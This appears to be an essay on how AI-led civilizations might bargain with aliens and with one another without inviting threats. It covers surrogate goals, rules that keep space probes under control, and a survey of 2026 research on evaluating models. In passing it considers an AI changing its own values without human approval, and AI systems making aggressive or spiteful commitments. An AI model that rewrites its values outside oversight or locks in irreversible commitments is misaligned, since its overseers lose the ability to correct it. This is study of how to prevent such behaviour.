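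A sensible safety rule could cause this kind of mistake. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, in order to keep it under control. If a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI can never adopt a surrogate goal to deflect threats. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible. That exception is cheap to write before the AI takes over, and perhaps impossible to add afterwards. (It also gives a badly designed AI an excuse to change its own values, so the wording would matter a great deal.)

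The order in which an AI makes decisions may also cause problems, because an agent that expects protection from conflict may demand too much. An AI has something to lose from threats against a surrogate goal if it adopts that goal before settling its demands, but not if it settles its demands first. In the second case, others may refuse to target the surrogate.

Whether the order matters depends on which condition a sensible counterpart would insist on before taking part, and nobody has shown which one that is. One possible condition is that an agent's demands stay the same whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. A stricter one is that the demands match what the agent would have chosen if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join. Under the stricter condition, surrogate goals probably have to come first, so the answer affects what developers should do before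 an AI begins making its own commitments.

### Which questions can wait

Only some of the candidate research needs to be done before a launch, namely the research that could change a decision nobody can later reverse.

| Question | What the research would produce | Decision it would inform | Evidence that could settle it | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can a civilization bargain without inviting threats? | A tested list of commitments that AI systems should avoid making early | What developers let an AI change about itself | Proofs, and experiments in which AI systems bargain | Handover to AI |
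| How can distant settlements keep the same policy? | A probe design with some fixed rules and a secure way to correct the rest | Whether a probe is fit to launch | Long trials of self-copying systems, including attempts to subvert them | First launch |
| Is attack harder than defence? | An estimate of how much more an attacker must spend | How heavily to arm a border | Physics and weapons tests | Long after launch, except for vacuum decay |
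| How common are civilizations? | A probability of having neighbours | Whether to expand, and how much to spend on preparing | Atmospheres of rocky planets, and searches for visible borders | Launch, if anyone can still prevent it |
| What do aliens value? | A forecast of how many care about suffering | Whether to rely on reciprocity, or leave space to others | Evolutionary biology, differently trained AI systems and, eventually, observation | Mostly after launch |

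Keeping a policy stable is partly an engineering problem with a known solution. If a probe stores three copies of its rules and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, a majority vote fails only about three times in a trillion, and more copies reduce the risk further. It is harder to keep each settlement interpreting the rules the same way, especially once it has rebuilt its own minds many times. *What can we say about the cosmic host* draws on earlier writing about interstellar government to suggest that long delays favour either small governments covering a few star systems or simple large-scale structures that can last. A rule such as "stop where the frontiers first touch" would probably survive better than a long treaty.

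A policy is harder to make believable if it can be corrected later. A commitment to refuse threats deters nobody if a message from home can cancel it, and a neighbouring civilization that learned to forge such messages could cancel it too. But a probe that accepts no corrections would keep its designers' errors forever. One compromise would be to make a few rules permanent, such as never creating suffering as a threat, and allow authenticated updates to everything else. Researchers could start testing this now, because the same choice arises for AI systems that build their own successors on Earth.

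Most questions about war don't need to be answered before launch, since settlers will have hundreds of millions of years to study weapons before they meet anyone. It would be a mistake to build today's best guess into the probes as a permanent rule. Specialists disagree even about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Millidge expects defence to win between galaxies, while JordanStone assumes that destructive power will eventually overwhelm any defence, with vacuum decay as the main example.

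Vacuum decay itself is more urgent because every independent settlement adds someone who might trigger it. JordanStone guesses there is a 50% chance that it is physically possible, and expects progress in particle physics to settle the question eventually. Even if it is possible, a civilization might not be able to trigger it. If one could, there would be a strong case for launching only a few closely supervised missions, or none.

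Better estimates of how common civilizations are would change how much to spend on preparation more than what to prepare. In the earlier illustration, conflicts involving an expanding civilization from Earth caused about 0.48 units of suffering in a crowded universe and 0.05 in a nearly empty one. A bargaining policy that halved the harm would prevent 0.24 units in the first case and 0.025 in the second, so an inexpensive policy would be worth having in both.

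The estimates matter more for deciding whether to expand at all, because in the same illustration expansion could reduce suffering only in the crowded universe. Telescope observations can narrow estimates of how often life arises, but they cannot determine which anthropic assumption to use, so some of this uncertainty may be permanent.

Research on alien values has made the least progress. In February 2025, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* reported that almost no one had compared what different civilizations would produce, although several groups had estimated how densely civilizations fill space. Riché's outline of the same series, *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, includes an assessment of whether anyone can make this comparison, which is a reasonable place to start.

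AI systems might serve as a crude substitute for independent minds. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) gave language models scenarios with three possible answers, to test whether they would put human welfare ahead of cosmic norms. Nearly all the models gave cosmic norms the least weight, with Google's Gemini as the exception. Different written principles changed some models' answers much less than others'. The questions were hypothetical, and developers have since released newer models. Still, systems trained on much the same human writing disagreed, which is a small reason to doubt that separate species would converge.

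### How the research could do harm

A paper on how to protect a compassionate civilization from threats also has to describe what that civilization fears and which threats would influence it. Publishing this probably makes little difference to aliens, since any that could travel between galaxies could work out extortion on their own. The danger is that a person or an AI system on Earth might learn the idea from published work long before anyone has a defence.

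*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency meant to help cooperation also makes aggressive commitments more credible. A race to commit could therefore become more likely if researchers develop ways for AI systems to verify each other's decision procedures before working out how to use those methods safely.

Attempts to promote safer bargaining might undermine it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers have studied when efforts to encourage safe Pareto improvements would make AI systems less able to use them. Training an AI to avoid one bad commitment could also change how it bargains in general. DiGiovanni therefore prefers to look for narrow, unambiguous reasoning failures and leave an AI's broader bargaining style alone.

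Secrecy reduces some of these risks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the unpublished arguments, which is a serious drawback in a field where plausible arguments often contain mistakes. The Center withholds much of its research on how to intervene safely. For now, it also plans to keep its test of AI reasoning about safe Pareto improvements internal, because training a model on the test might improve the model's conceptual reasoning more widely.

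Warning against hasty commitments could also encourage people to make them, since anyone who believes that surrogate goals have to come first, or that the first mover wins, has a reason to hurry. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues for making at least some agreements early, while the parties still don't know who will be powerful and can agree on terms that benefit everyone. As safeguards, it proposes requiring the parties to show that they understand the deal, limiting the share of future resources they can stake, and giving them a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

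Forethought discusses agreements on Earth, and nobody can sign a treaty with a civilization they have not met. But the safeguards would also suit promises that a civilization makes to itself before launch. Capping what is at stake seems especially useful, because it limits the damage from a mistake without making the promise easy to cancel. Allowing a promise to be voided is more problematic, because it weakens deterrence in the same way as a correction from home.

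### Who was working on this in 2026

The most relevant research in 2026 was about conflict between AI systems and was mostly done without aliens in mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February on what AI companies could do to make safe Pareto improvements more likely, and published its research agenda in April. By the time of its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center had posted a first report on testing AI models, begun building its reasoning benchmark, and scheduled a four-week online course for August to find more researchers. The update describes progress as limited by "very limited capacity". One of the Center's eight summer fellows was working on safe Pareto improvements, and the update lists no project on aliens.

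*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how to test models for certain failures and what should count as a clear failure. The tests check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. They also check whether models misunderstand safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) or fail to gather information before a high-stakes decision. DiGiovanni plans to move from ordinary conversations to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. Bad results would give developers specific problems to fix, although it is unclear how much the behaviour of current models reveals about later ones.

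A few others were working on related problems. In March, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) hosted a seminar by Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, on safe Pareto improvements as commitments that don't require compromise. In February, JordanStone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) returned to the dangers of interstellar travel to look for the solutions that the earlier essay had left open.

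The bargaining research would be useful even if Earth's descendants never met another civilization. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024), the paper on program games discussed earlier, is about AI systems that advise people or act for them, and such systems could face each other within years. Research on spite is also useful in both cases. In 2025 the Center studied whether training an AI on games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss makes it spiteful in other settings. A spiteful system would be dangerous in a dispute between companies, and more dangerous at a frontier between civilizations.

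Not all results transfer to conflict with aliens, because distance makes commitments much harder to verify. Results that need little verification would be the most useful. For instance, DiGiovanni is asking whether an AI could reassure others by adopting a surrogate goal and taking over all the bargaining, so that they would only have to check its goals and not predict everything it might have done.
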